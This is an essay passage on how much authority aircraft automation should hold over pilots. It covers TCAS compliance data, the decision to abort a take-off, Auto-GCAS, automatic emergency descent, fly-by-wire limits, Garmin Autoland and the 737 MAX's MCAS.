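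If the 34% figure were right, a third of the responses by trained crews would have made an emergency worse. The revised edition, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), gives a reason to doubt the figure but does not settle the matter. It removed duplicate encounters, which left 1,176 first instructions lasting at least 8 seconds, and added a second method of judging the responses. The original method compares the aircraft's vertical speed after 8 seconds with the speed that the instruction requires. The added method checks whether the vertical speed has changed by then as much as ICAO's standard response (5 seconds to react, then 0.25 g) would allow.

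About 65% of the instructions told a pilot to level off, usually from a climb or descent. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute, close to the average that Michalski and Drozdowski calculated. A pilot who reacts after 5 seconds can reduce the climb by about 1,450 feet a minute in the next 3 seconds, so at the 8-second mark the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute. This can count as an opposite response under the original method, even though the pilot did what ICAO expects.

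| Response after 8 seconds | Original method | Added method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | No separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Michalski and Drozdowski want onboard recordings before deciding which method is better, but they suspect the original method counts too many opposite responses. The added method also agrees better with pilots' own reports. EUROCONTROL surveyed 3,800 pilots from 90 countries, and *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, estimates from their answers that pilots do not follow about 11% of instructions. The added method classifies 10% as no response or an opposite response. Some of that agreement may be coincidence, since the pilots were volunteers recalling events from the past five years.

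Radar times a pilot's response imprecisely because the instruction may have appeared up to about 4 seconds before the ground system recorded it, and the system estimates height and vertical speed from imperfect data. A more basic problem is that many instructions occur when nothing is wrong. If one aircraft is climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another, TCAS may predict a collision even though the pilot intends to level off in time. A pilot who knows this may respond late without causing any danger. The figures for level-off instructions are therefore weak evidence of how pilots behave when a collision is likely.

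Pilots responded less well to instructions to climb or descend. Even by the added method, they followed only 85 of 270 and did not respond to 63. In 38 of the 270 cases, the aircraft was flying level when the instruction came, as in the previous section's example of a pilot with about 7 seconds to respond. Two of those 38 pilots followed the instruction fully, and 24 did not respond.

Pilots sometimes have good reasons for not following an instruction. *TCAS RA Survey* found that in 15% of the cases where pilots did not follow an instruction, it ended before they could act, and 11% of the cases happened close to the ground. The most common reason, at 45%, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft and chose to avoid it by eye, which the survey does not count as a valid reason. It classes about 38% of all the cases as possibly legitimate.

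In the radar study's close encounters with an instruction to climb, the aircraft passed an average of 625 feet apart vertically when the pilot followed the instruction and 297 feet apart when the pilot did not respond. Only two pilots in this comparison followed the instruction, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

A comparison of airline and business pilots gives Inagaki's premise some support. By the added method, airline pilots followed 59% of instructions and did not respond to 6%, while pilots of business aircraft followed 40% and did not respond to 16%. Frequent simulator checks may help explain the gap, but Michalski and Drozdowski did not measure training, and the two groups fly different aircraft on different kinds of trips.

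The study also found professional pilots making a mistake similar to the drivers' confusion about cruise control. TCAS has a mode that shows nearby traffic but never gives an instruction. Crews sometimes select it deliberately for short periods, so the analysts ignored brief use and use at low altitude. That left 696 of 122,068 airline flights, or 0.6%, in this mode. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of these crews selected it by mistake. The display still shows other aircraft, so a crew may not notice that TCAS will not tell them how to avoid one.

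### Better training or an automatic response

Radar shows what pilots did but not whether different training would have changed it. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, examined this in simulator experiments. Airline pilots flew towards Dallas–Fort Worth in busy traffic under the direction of an air traffic controller, and the researchers urged them to use their best judgement.

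On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of the time an instruction was active, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. Pritchett and Fleming looked at several ways to improve compliance. Changes to the traffic display made no significant difference, but a training programme was effective. An automatic response to the instruction made full compliance more common, but compliance fell sharply when TCAS called for a crossing climb, in which the aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. Some pilots may have disconnected the autopilot because climbing towards another aircraft can look like a mistake.

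*Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories*, which uses TCAS as a case study, argues that as automation takes over more tasks, its success depends increasingly on people's reasoning about when to disengage it. That reasoning is harder to teach than a standard climb. If the paper is right, automating the response does not remove the need for a good operator.

The training programme combined demonstrations with practice in realistic traffic. Eighteen airline pilots took it and then flew 12 traffic events. The researchers compared them with 16 pilots who had not taken it. The trained pilots were quicker to disconnect the autopilot and to begin complying. The percentage of time in compliance did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because it was already so high.

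Training helped most where pilots had a reason to hesitate or to overdo the manoeuvre. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* reports that training increased compliance when pilots had conflicting information from TCAS and air traffic control. Fleming, Pritchett and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing Aggressive Responses to TCAS*, found fewer overly aggressive responses among trained pilots. Such responses have injured passengers and crew, but training standards at the time did not address them.

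A pilot in a simulator expects something to happen, which makes the exercise easier than the real event. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots whose instructors do not warn them of a coming TCAS instruction in simulators tend to react better in flight. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a poster based on the survey, therefore recommends regular, realistic simulator sessions without a warning. In training, pilots practise crossing climbs and descents only around 30% of the time, although these manoeuvres are the most likely to seem wrong.

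### Losing skill through lack of practice

Automation can also reduce operator quality by taking away practice. Victor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies, which found that more automation improved routine performance but left operators less aware of the situation and less able to recover when something went wrong. The studies covered process control and aviation, where many operators are professionals.

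To find out which skills suffer, Stephen Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display, working out the next step in the route, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

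The skills that suffered in Casner's experiment are the ones a pilot needs first after an unexpected failure, which makes it harder for a designer to count on the pilot as a backup.

Some emergencies call for skills that pilots have never practised. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and the crew did not recover it. French investigators found that the co-pilots, though fully qualified, had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

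Airlines can add such cases to the simulator programme and encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions are easy. A car owner who lets the car steer for most of each journey also loses practice, but no licence rule requires them to make up for it.

### How much training helps in rare emergencies

Drozdowski and Michalski calculated that a TCAS instruction occurs about once every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one roughly every nine years. Pilots cannot stay quick and accurate at responding to such a rare event through experience alone, but they can practise it in a simulator in an afternoon. This is the main advantage airliner cockpit designers have over car designers.

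That advantage can't be measured by comparing the 10% of TCAS instructions that got no response or an opposite one with the 28% of drivers who crashed on the test track. The pilots had more time and received a specific instruction from an alarm. The drivers received no warning and had to realise for themselves that the car would not act. A fair comparison would give both groups the same kind of warning and enough time to use it.

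A rough calculation shows how much a 10% failure rate matters. By the estimates in the previous section, TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 62 if both crews respond and about 8 if only one aircraft has it. Suppose that each crew fails to respond one time in ten, independently of the other, and that a crew which does not respond is no better off than one without TCAS. The remaining risk, as a share of the risk without TCAS, is then:

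(0.9² ÷ 62) + (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 8) + 0.1² = 0.046

TCAS would therefore cut the risk by a factor of about 22 instead of 62. More than two-thirds of the remaining risk would come from encounters in which at least one crew did not respond. The true failure rate in dangerous encounters may be lower than 10%, since pilots may ignore instructions mostly when they can see there is no danger.

If better training halved the failure rate to 5%, the factor would rise to about 35. An automatic response that never failed would bring the factor back to 62, but only if pilots did not disconnect it when the instruction looked wrong.

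## Who should decide whether to abort a take-off?

Airline pilots regularly practise engine failures during take-off in the simulator. They are taught to stop if an engine fails before the aircraft reaches a speed called V1, and to take off on the remaining power and come back to land if it fails at V1 or later. Crews still get this wrong, in large part because they have so little time to decide.

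The crew works out V1 before each take-off from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. Inagaki defines it by two limits: the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still halt on the remaining runway, and the lowest speed at which the aircraft can continue with one engine out and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway. On a long runway the first limit is higher than the second, so a late stop may still succeed. On a runway that is just long enough, the two limits are equal. Either way, the pilot must have taken the first action to stop by V1, and so must decide before reaching it.

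If an "engine failure" alert appears during take-off, the pilot should stop before V1 and continue after it. The pilot therefore has to check the airspeed as well as the alert, while the airspeed is rising by several knots a second. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists four tasks: recognising the alert, analysing the situation, deciding whether it justifies stopping, and pulling back the throttles. The pilot has one or two seconds for all four. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure, and some alerts are false.

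Suppose an aircraft is gaining 3.5 knots a second and an engine fails 4 knots below V1. It reaches V1 in 4 ÷ 3.5 = 1.1 seconds. If a twin-engine aircraft has really lost the thrust of one engine, it will accelerate less than half as fast and take 2.3 seconds or more. But an engine that is on fire or has a faulty sensor may still deliver full thrust. The pilot then has only 1.1 seconds, about as long as the driver in the earlier example who was approaching a stopped car at 100 km/h, and much less than the 5 seconds ICAO allows for responding to TCAS.

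Near V1 an airliner covers about 250 feet (76 metres) a second, according to *ヒューマンマシンシステム* ("Human–machine systems"; Inagaki, 1997). Suppose the runway is just long enough for a stop begun at V1, and the aircraft slows at 3 m/s². If the pilot begins to stop one second late, while the aircraft is still accelerating, the aircraft runs off the end of the runway at about 53 knots. A two-second delay raises that speed to about 75 knots.

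Inagaki cites an FAA analysis of accidents between 1959 and 1990 in which aircraft overran the runway after an aborted take-off. Inappropriate aborts begun above V1 caused 58% of them. Like the Japanese crash figures, the analysis covers only accidents, so it cannot be used to work out how often pilots make this mistake. The FAA published the figure in a training aid, evidently because it believed better training would help. Some of the 58% may therefore be due to how pilots were trained then, rather than to too little time to decide.

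Even so, training may not solve the whole problem. Inagaki points out that a few seconds is a suitable time for a practised physical skill, but deciding whether to abort requires the pilot to identify what has happened and apply a rule, or even to reason about something unfamiliar. In his example, an engine failed on a Garuda Indonesia DC-10 as it was lifting off from Fukuoka, Japan, in June 1996, and the captain aborted the take-off well above V1. The aircraft ran off the runway and burned, and three of the 275 people on board died.

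### Inagaki's model of the decision

Inagaki built a probability model to work out whether the pilot or a computer should decide to abort a take-off. In the model, a sensor alerts the pilot to an engine failure, but the alert may be false. The pilot may believe a false alert, reject a true one, or hesitate because it is unclear whether the alert is true. Each wrong or late decision carries a loss. Once an alert has sounded, the model compares the expected losses, meaning each loss multiplied by its probability.

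A much simpler model than Inagaki's is enough to show where his results come from. Let x be the chance that an attempt to stop begins too late, and L the loss from an overrun. Let p be the chance that the alert is true, and G the loss from continuing with a failed engine. Ignoring the small cost of stopping for nothing:

expected loss from trying to stop = x × L

expected loss from continuing = p × G

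As the aircraft approaches V1, x rises because less time is left. G falls because the aircraft is closer to the speed at which it can safely continue on one engine. The table uses invented values, with L set at 100 and p at 80%.

| Speed when the alert sounds | x | G | Loss from trying to stop | Loss from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well below V1 | 0% | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Somewhat below V1 | 10% | 30 | 10 | 24 |
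| Just below V1 | 50% | 5 | 50 | 4 |

Well below V1, the right action depends on whether the engine has really failed. There is time to find out, and a pilot may recognise a false alert or notice something that the sensor does not measure. A computer that aborted the take-off at every alert would be just as safe in this example, but it would also abort for false alerts. Inagaki's first result is that the pilot should have authority here, with the automation at level 4, where it only advises.

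Just below V1, continuing the take-off is better whether the alert is true or false, so the pilot's judgement can no longer improve the outcome, and hesitation can make it much worse. The second result is therefore that the computer should have authority, at level 6 or higher, if the pilot may hesitate over whether the alert is correct. The condition is necessary because a pilot who always continued at once would do as well as the computer.

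Third, at speeds between these two, the better choice depends on the situation. With the values in the middle row, trying to stop is better. If only 30% of alerts were true, the expected loss from continuing would fall to 9, and continuing would be slightly better. Checking the alert would therefore help, but it takes time. If another second of checking raised x from 10% to 30%, the loss from trying to stop would rise to 30, and the pilot would have done better to stop without checking.

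Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) summarise the general principle behind Inagaki's model, which is that automation should control a task when the human cannot respond effectively in the time available. Training matters in the simplified version because it lowers x. Just below V1, however, training that cut the proportion of late stops from 50% to 10% would still leave an expected loss of 10, compared with 4 for continuing. Trying to stop would be the better choice only if the pilot were late less than once in 25 attempts. Good training therefore justifies leaving the pilot in charge when there is enough time, but even very good training may not be sufficient when only one second is left.

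Inagaki's paper of 2000 describes these results as proved and concludes that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The proof holds under the model's assumptions. To determine the speed at which authority should pass to the computer, someone still has to estimate how often real sensors give false alerts and how often real pilots hesitate.

### The simulator experiment

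Inagaki also concluded from the model that the pilot could keep authority throughout only if the display gave a direct "go" or "abort" message instead of "engine failure". The computer would then compare the failure with the speed, and the pilot would only have to act.

In 1999 Inagaki, Yasuhiko Takae and Neville Moray tested both remedies on a simulator of a twin-engined aircraft. They varied the phase of the take-off, the type of message and who had control. In the manual mode the human always made the decision. In the other mode, which used Inagaki's situation-adaptive autonomy, the computer could move between levels 4 and 6. It took over only to continue the take-off, and only when it determined that the human could no longer begin to stop before V1.

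The "go" and "abort" messages significantly reduced overruns compared with the "engine failure" alert. Even with these messages, some overruns occurred in the manual mode, but none occurred when the computer could take over.

The last result is not very surprising, because late aborts cause overruns, and a computer designed to prevent late aborts would remove most overruns if it worked as intended. The experiment does show that better advice alone was not enough to prevent them. But counting overruns misses the opposite error, which is to continue the take-off in an aircraft that cannot fly. A system that takes over only to continue the take-off could make that error more common. Inagaki's summary also doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't tell how close to zero the true overrun rate is. If there were 100 runs without an overrun, for example, the true rate could still be as high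 as about 3%.

A simulator lets researchers repeat the same failure at the same speed and change only the message, which nobody could safely do on a runway. But participants expect something to go wrong, as pilots do in TCAS training, so pilots may hesitate more often in real take-offs, which would strengthen the case for letting the computer decide. On the other hand, a simulated engine fails only in the ways its programmers thought of, which makes the computer look more reliable than it would be in service.

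*Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) again found direct "go" and "abort" messages more effective than an "engine failure" caution, but called such advice "time-fragile". An "abort" message that appears 4 knots below V1 may be wrong 1.1 seconds later, when the pilot's hand reaches the throttles. The designer can allow for this by switching the message to "go" slightly before V1, but has to guess how quickly the pilot will react. Inagaki and his colleagues argued that advice which expires so fast may affect pilots' trust in the automation and confidence in themselves. They proposed displaying the message's time-fragility, but a pilot with one second left has little time to read it.

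### Automation of take-off today

In airline service the crew still decides whether to stop or continue, but automation can influence the choice by controlling what the pilot hears. Inagaki explains that if an engine catches fire during take-off, the aircraft may delay the fire bell until it has climbed to about 400 feet or until about 25 seconds have passed since V1. This gives the crew one less reason to attempt a late stop. The automation therefore has considerable influence, but it is still human-centred because the pilot keeps the controls.

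Other systems help carry out the decision. On many airliners the brakes apply full pressure automatically once the pilot closes the throttles to abort. The Boeing 777's engines are so powerful that losing one can swing the aircraft sideways harder than a pilot can easily correct. *Improvement of Safety Through Automation* (Inagaki, 2008) describes how the aircraft's computer moves the rudder automatically when the thrust of the two engines differs by more than about 10% of their rated thrust. The computer keeps the aircraft straight but does not decide whether to abort.

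In December 2019 an Airbus A350-1000 test aircraft took off automatically, using cameras to follow the runway, while pilots monitored it. But a computer can perform control tasks well, such as keeping to the centreline and raising the nose at the right speed, without being able to judge whether a strange vibration is a reason to stop.

The first argument against giving a computer that judgement is that computers and sensors fail. As Inagaki acknowledges, the crew would therefore have to monitor the computer on top of their existing work, and they have almost no attention to spare during a take-off. If the computer could only continue the take-off near V1, a false engine alert would do little harm, but if it could also abort, a faulty sensor might cause a high-speed stop.

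Regulators' principles also partly discourage automating the decision to abort. Under the FAA's 2003 design standard, the high risk and uncertainty of an engine failure near V1 are reasons against automatic action, but the pilot's lack of time is a reason for it.

Pilots would also have to accept the system. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) considered automation that can take authority in an emergency necessary for safety, but cautioned that it was unclear whether people would accept it. A pilot who resisted the computer during take-off could end up fighting it for control, as happened before the crash at Nagoya.

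Pilots have a good practical reason to want to make the final decision, because an aircraft above V1 is not always able to fly. In March 2017, an MD-83 was taking off from Ypsilanti, Michigan, with 116 people on board when the captain pulled back on the controls and the nose did not rise because the elevator had jammed. The captain aborted the take-off far above V1, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Everyone survived, and US investigators praised the decision.

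A computer that blocked every abort after V1 would probably have killed the people on that aircraft. The computer in the 1999 experiment would not have intervened, because it responded only to engine failures and both engines were working. That computer would be more dangerous if an engine failed and the controls jammed on the same take-off, because it would then block the abort. A designer could reduce this risk by letting the pilot override the computer with a deliberate extra action, but a pilot who wrongly decided to stop could use the same override.

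## Which aircraft systems act without the pilot's consent?

The crew still decides whether to abort a take-off, but aircraft already have several systems that act without waiting for the pilot's approval. These systems are exceptions to the principle that the human must be in command, which aviation has worked out more fully than any other industry. The table shows what triggers each system, how a pilot can override it and roughly where it falls on Sheridan's scale.

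| System | Trigger | Pilot's override | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ground collision avoidance (fighters) | The aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not pulled up | Yes | 4, rising to 6 |
| Automatic emergency descent | The cabin loses pressure and the crew does not respond | Yes, by cancelling it or taking the controls | 6 |
| TCAS flown by the autopilot | TCAS issues an instruction while the autopilot is on | Yes, by disconnecting the autopilot | 6.5 or higher |
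| Thrust asymmetry compensation | One engine gives much less thrust than the other | Yes, with the rudder pedals | 7 |
| Emergency Autoland (light aircraft and business jets) | Someone presses a button, the pilot is inactive for too long, or the cabin loses pressure | Yes, by disconnecting it | About 6 when it starts by itself |
| Airbus limits on pilot inputs | The pilot asks for more than the limit | Not with the normal controls | Near 10, but only at the limit |
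| Boeing limits on pilot inputs | The pilot approaches the limit | Yes, by pushing or pulling harder | Does not fit the scale |

The scale doesn't fit the last two rows well because it describes a computer that proposes or takes an action, whereas a limit stops the pilot from taking one.

### Pulling up from the ground

Terrain warnings do not prevent every crash into the ground. Inagaki cites an analysis of commercial jets that flew into terrain under the crew's control between 1987 and 1996. In 30% of the accidents, the ground proximity warning system failed to detect the terrain ahead. In another 38%, it warned too late or the pilot responded improperly. The enhanced system, which has a terrain database, can fix missing and late warnings, but it cannot help a pilot who responds too late to a timely one. The analysis combines late warnings and improper responses in one figure, so it does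 not show how many crashes only an automatic pull-up could have prevented.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on fighter aircraft can act without the pilot's consent. As Inagaki described it before it entered service, the system first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up hard, it stays at level 4 and takes no further action. Otherwise it rises to level 6, flies the manoeuvre and returns control once the terrain ahead is clear. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in late 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, an account by one of the system's developers, Auto-GCAS combines precise navigation with a terrain map and a model of what the aircraft can do. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last possible moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

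The late timing matters because fighter pilots dive towards the ground on purpose. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second (about 490 knots) loses about 210 metres of height while levelling out with a 5 g pull-up. It would lose that height in 1.7 seconds if it kept diving. If rolling upright takes another second, the system has to act about 2.7 seconds before impact. Giving the pilot 5 seconds to veto the manoeuvre would mean announcing it 7.7 seconds before impact, when a pilot practising an attack might still be diving safely. A pilot who was awake and watching would almost certainly have pulled up by 2.7 seconds before impact, so the system can treat the lack of a response as good evidence that none is coming.

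The pilot often cannot respond. Hard turns drain blood from the head, and a pilot can lose consciousness for several seconds. Lockheed Martin describes a student pilot who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre with the Arizona Air National Guard. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness in time to pull harder.

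*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) summary, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, but the total seems to grow slowly, since an earlier AFRL count, whose latest save was in July 2020, had already reached 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone, which is easier with an unconscious student than with a distracted pilot.

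Auto-GCAS addresses the largest cause of death among F-16 pilots, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, which accounts for 75% of their deaths and 26% of aircraft losses (Weber, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, 2024). AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The U.S. Air Force was still extending and upgrading it in 2026 (*Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

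The same team built a version that also prevents mid-air collisions, and it performed well in 2017 flight tests. But when AFRL described it, the Air Force had not put it into service, because fighters lacked a suitable data link to share their positions, speeds and altitudes.

An automatic pull-up would be harder to design for an airliner. Airliners are built for about 2.5 g, so the system would have to act much earlier, when a crew approaching an airport among mountains might still be planning to turn away. Airline crews also need one less, because their terrain warning gives 20 to 30 seconds' notice.

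### Loss of cabin pressure

At 35,000 feet the air is too thin to keep a person conscious. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure, the pilots can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, according to an FAA figure cited in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study of flying airliners with fewer pilots. They must put on oxygen masks at once and then descend, usually to about 10,000 feet. The descent takes several minutes, but a pilot wearing a mask can stay conscious that long. The danger is that neither pilot gets a mask on, or that pressure falls so gradually that nobody notices.

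Some aircraft can make the descent automatically. The system warns the crew and begins a countdown. If they neither cancel it nor move the controls, the aircraft turns off its route to avoid traffic below and descends quickly.

Level 6 works unusually well for automatic descent. A short veto period is usually a poor way to obtain consent, because a busy or confused person may fail to use it. But the lack of oxygen that makes the descent necessary also stops the pilots from cancelling it. If the crew is alert and has the situation under control, they can easily cancel the descent, so a false alarm does little harm.

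An automatic descent brings the aircraft down to breathable air, but the pilots may not recover. In 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost pressure and flew on for nearly four hours without a response from its pilots. It crashed in South Dakota, and all six people on board died. An automatic descent might have revived the crew, but if it had not, someone would still have had to land the aircraft.

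### Following TCAS and holding the runway

When TCAS issues an instruction, the traditional procedure is for the pilot to disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. Pilots rarely fly by hand at cruising altitude, and EUROCONTROL's radar data suggest that many fly the manoeuvre imprecisely. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly it instead. The pilot hears the instruction as the aircraft starts to respond, which puts the function at level 6.5 or higher. The pilot can still take over by disconnecting the autopilot.

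This function does not fit neatly with Inagaki's two factors, because airline pilots have the training and, usually, the time to follow TCAS advisories themselves. A good pilot could fly the response, but the case for automating it is that a computer flies it more accurately and reliably. The pilot still has to decide whether to interfere, and that decision was the weak point in the simulator runs with crossing climbs.

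An automatic manoeuvre can also startle the crew. Rutten and colleagues note that a surprise interrupts whatever the pilot was doing, and that a second pilot can help limit the consequences.

Thrust asymmetry compensation, which moves the Boeing 777's rudder when one engine loses thrust, is at level 7 because it acts first and informs the pilot afterwards. It also moves the rudder pedals, so the pilot quickly feels the correction and can override it by pushing the pedals.

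Few people object to this system, although it is higher on the automation scale than Auto-GCAS. One reason is that a pilot almost always wants the aircraft to go straight after an engine failure, so the computer does not have to infer the pilot's intention. Another is that the system controls only the rudder, and the scale measures how independently a system acts, not how much it controls. The system's safety record is hard to measure because nobody files an accident report when a take-off stays straight.

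### Limits on what the pilot can command

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and move the rudder, elevators and other surfaces, so the designer can program them to block a dangerous input. Airbus did this on the A320, which entered service in 1988. In normal operation, the pilot cannot bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, pull more than 2.5 g or stall it by pulling back on the stick. These limits are hard protection, because the pilot cannot exceed them with any amount of force on the stick. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large for it to produce enough lift.

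Boeing chose soft protection for the 777. The controls become heavier as the aircraft nears a stall or banks too steeply, but the pilot can override the resistance by applying more force.

The case for hard limits is that they save time in an emergency as well as preventing errors, because the pilot can react strongly without having to be careful. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back, and the computers will hold the aircraft at the steepest climb possible without stalling. In an aircraft without this protection, the pilot has to pull hard but not too hard while watching the airspeed.

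Boeing lets pilots exceed the limits because they may one day need to. The Boeing 747 that dived towards the Pacific in 1985 reached about 5 g as its captain pulled out. That load, roughly twice the design limit, damaged the aircraft, but everyone survived. A limit of 2.5 g might have made the recovery too slow. But an Airbus with its protections working would have resisted the roll that started the dive, so the case is not conclusive.

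The landing of an Airbus A320 on the Hudson River in 2009 is also ambiguous. Both engines had failed and the aircraft was gliding slowly. The captain could pull the stick fully back just before touchdown without fear of stalling, but US investigators found that the computers weakened the effect of his last inputs, so the nose rose less than he commanded.

Hard limits are only as reliable as the sensor data they use. In 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of a very high angle of attack, and the flight control computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond at first. The sudden dives threw people against the ceiling and injured more than 100.

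If the computers detect bad data, they remove some of the limits. On Air France Flight 447, the loss of reliable airspeed readings switched off the stall protection when the crew needed it. Accident statistics do not show clearly which philosophy is better, because both manufacturers' aircraft rarely crash and differ in many other ways.

### An aircraft that lands itself

Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, developed Emergency Autoland with the Payne Stewart accident in mind. A passenger can start it by pressing a button if the pilot collapses. It can also start by itself if the pilot does nothing for too long, or after an automatic emergency descent. The system announces the emergency by radio and flies to an airport it chooses by weighing runway length, wind, weather and terrain. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

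Garmin designed Autoland to work with no human input because the person in the cockpit may have no training. It gave passengers a touchscreen for talking to air traffic control so that they would keep their hands off the flight controls. This is an extreme case of Inagaki's argument about operator quality. Time to respond matters less, since the flight to the airport can take 20 minutes or more, but the extra time does not help a passenger who cannot fly.

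*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency. Most of the aircraft are new. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that owners had the system added to nearly 250 of them after delivery, and that it became available on twin-engine jets for the first time in 2026.

The one activation happened on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-propeller aircraft, was flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the operator's account. As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near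 Denver and began broadcasting that the pilot was incapacitated.

Both pilots were in fact conscious. Another pilot heard someone report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask. But the airport controller assumed the King Air had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and kept other aircraft away. It landed safely and stopped on the runway.

The operator said that the pilots chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. It also cited the system's "all-or-nothing" design, which meant, for example, that the pilots could not take back the radio and keep the automatic navigation. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reports a recording in which one pilot said they could talk only on the emergency frequency. They would have had to cancel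 Autoland to change it.

The pilots were using Autoland in a way that Garmin had not planned for. Airliners that land automatically in fog carry two or three copies of critical equipment. Regulators let Garmin meet a lower standard of reliability because an aircraft with an incapacitated crew would almost certainly crash without Autoland. The flight manual therefore restricts Autoland to emergencies in which the pilot is incapacitated. It does not mention that the system cannot break off a landing and try again, which a pilot supervising it would want to know.

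How reliable Autoland must be depends on whether the crew can fly the aircraft. Autoland makes a flight safer whenever the chance of a crash is lower with it on than with it off. If the crew is unconscious, a crash is almost certain without Autoland, so even a system that failed one time in ten would save most such flights. Two healthy pilots in difficult weather might crash one time in a thousand, so Autoland would have to crash less often than that to be worth using.

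One successful landing is weak evidence of how well Autoland works. Its main purpose, landing the aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated, remains unproven outside testing because nobody on the flight was incapacitated. Garmin told The Air Current that it was learning from the event, and the FAA said it was investigating. If pilots now treat Autoland as a useful assistant when a flight goes badly, the reasons for accepting a lower standard become weaker.

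### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a system that could adjust the tail repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because its engines, which were larger and mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, made the nose rise too easily when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It operated when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack appeared too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

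Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees over about 9 seconds. The pilot could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but if the false reading continued, MCAS could start again 5 seconds after the pilot released the switch. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.

Another pair of switches would have disabled MCAS completely. But pilots had to recognise the problem first, and Boeing had left the system out of the manual. Operator quality includes knowledge of the system, so this omission lowered the quality of every crew that flew the aircraft, however good their general training was.

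Boeing also misjudged how quickly pilots would respond. It assumed that they would recognise and correct an unwanted activation in about 4 seconds, during which MCAS would move the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees. A US congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator in 2012, long enough for MCAS to move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees. The Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crews were also dealing with a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and with airspeed and altitude readings that disagreed.

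The day before the Lion Air accident, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, used the switches and completed the flight. The Ethiopian crew used the switches too, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back with the hand-operated wheel. They appear to have restored the electrical power to use the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

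The table's question of whether a pilot can override a system is therefore too simple. Pilots could officially override MCAS, but an override is useful only if the pilot knows that the system exists, can tell that it is acting and has time to stop it before the aircraft becomes too difficult to control. MCAS is also hard to place on Sheridan's scale. It might be level 7, because the trim wheels beside the pilots turned when it moved the stabiliser, but the wheels also turn during normal flight and no message explained why they were turning.

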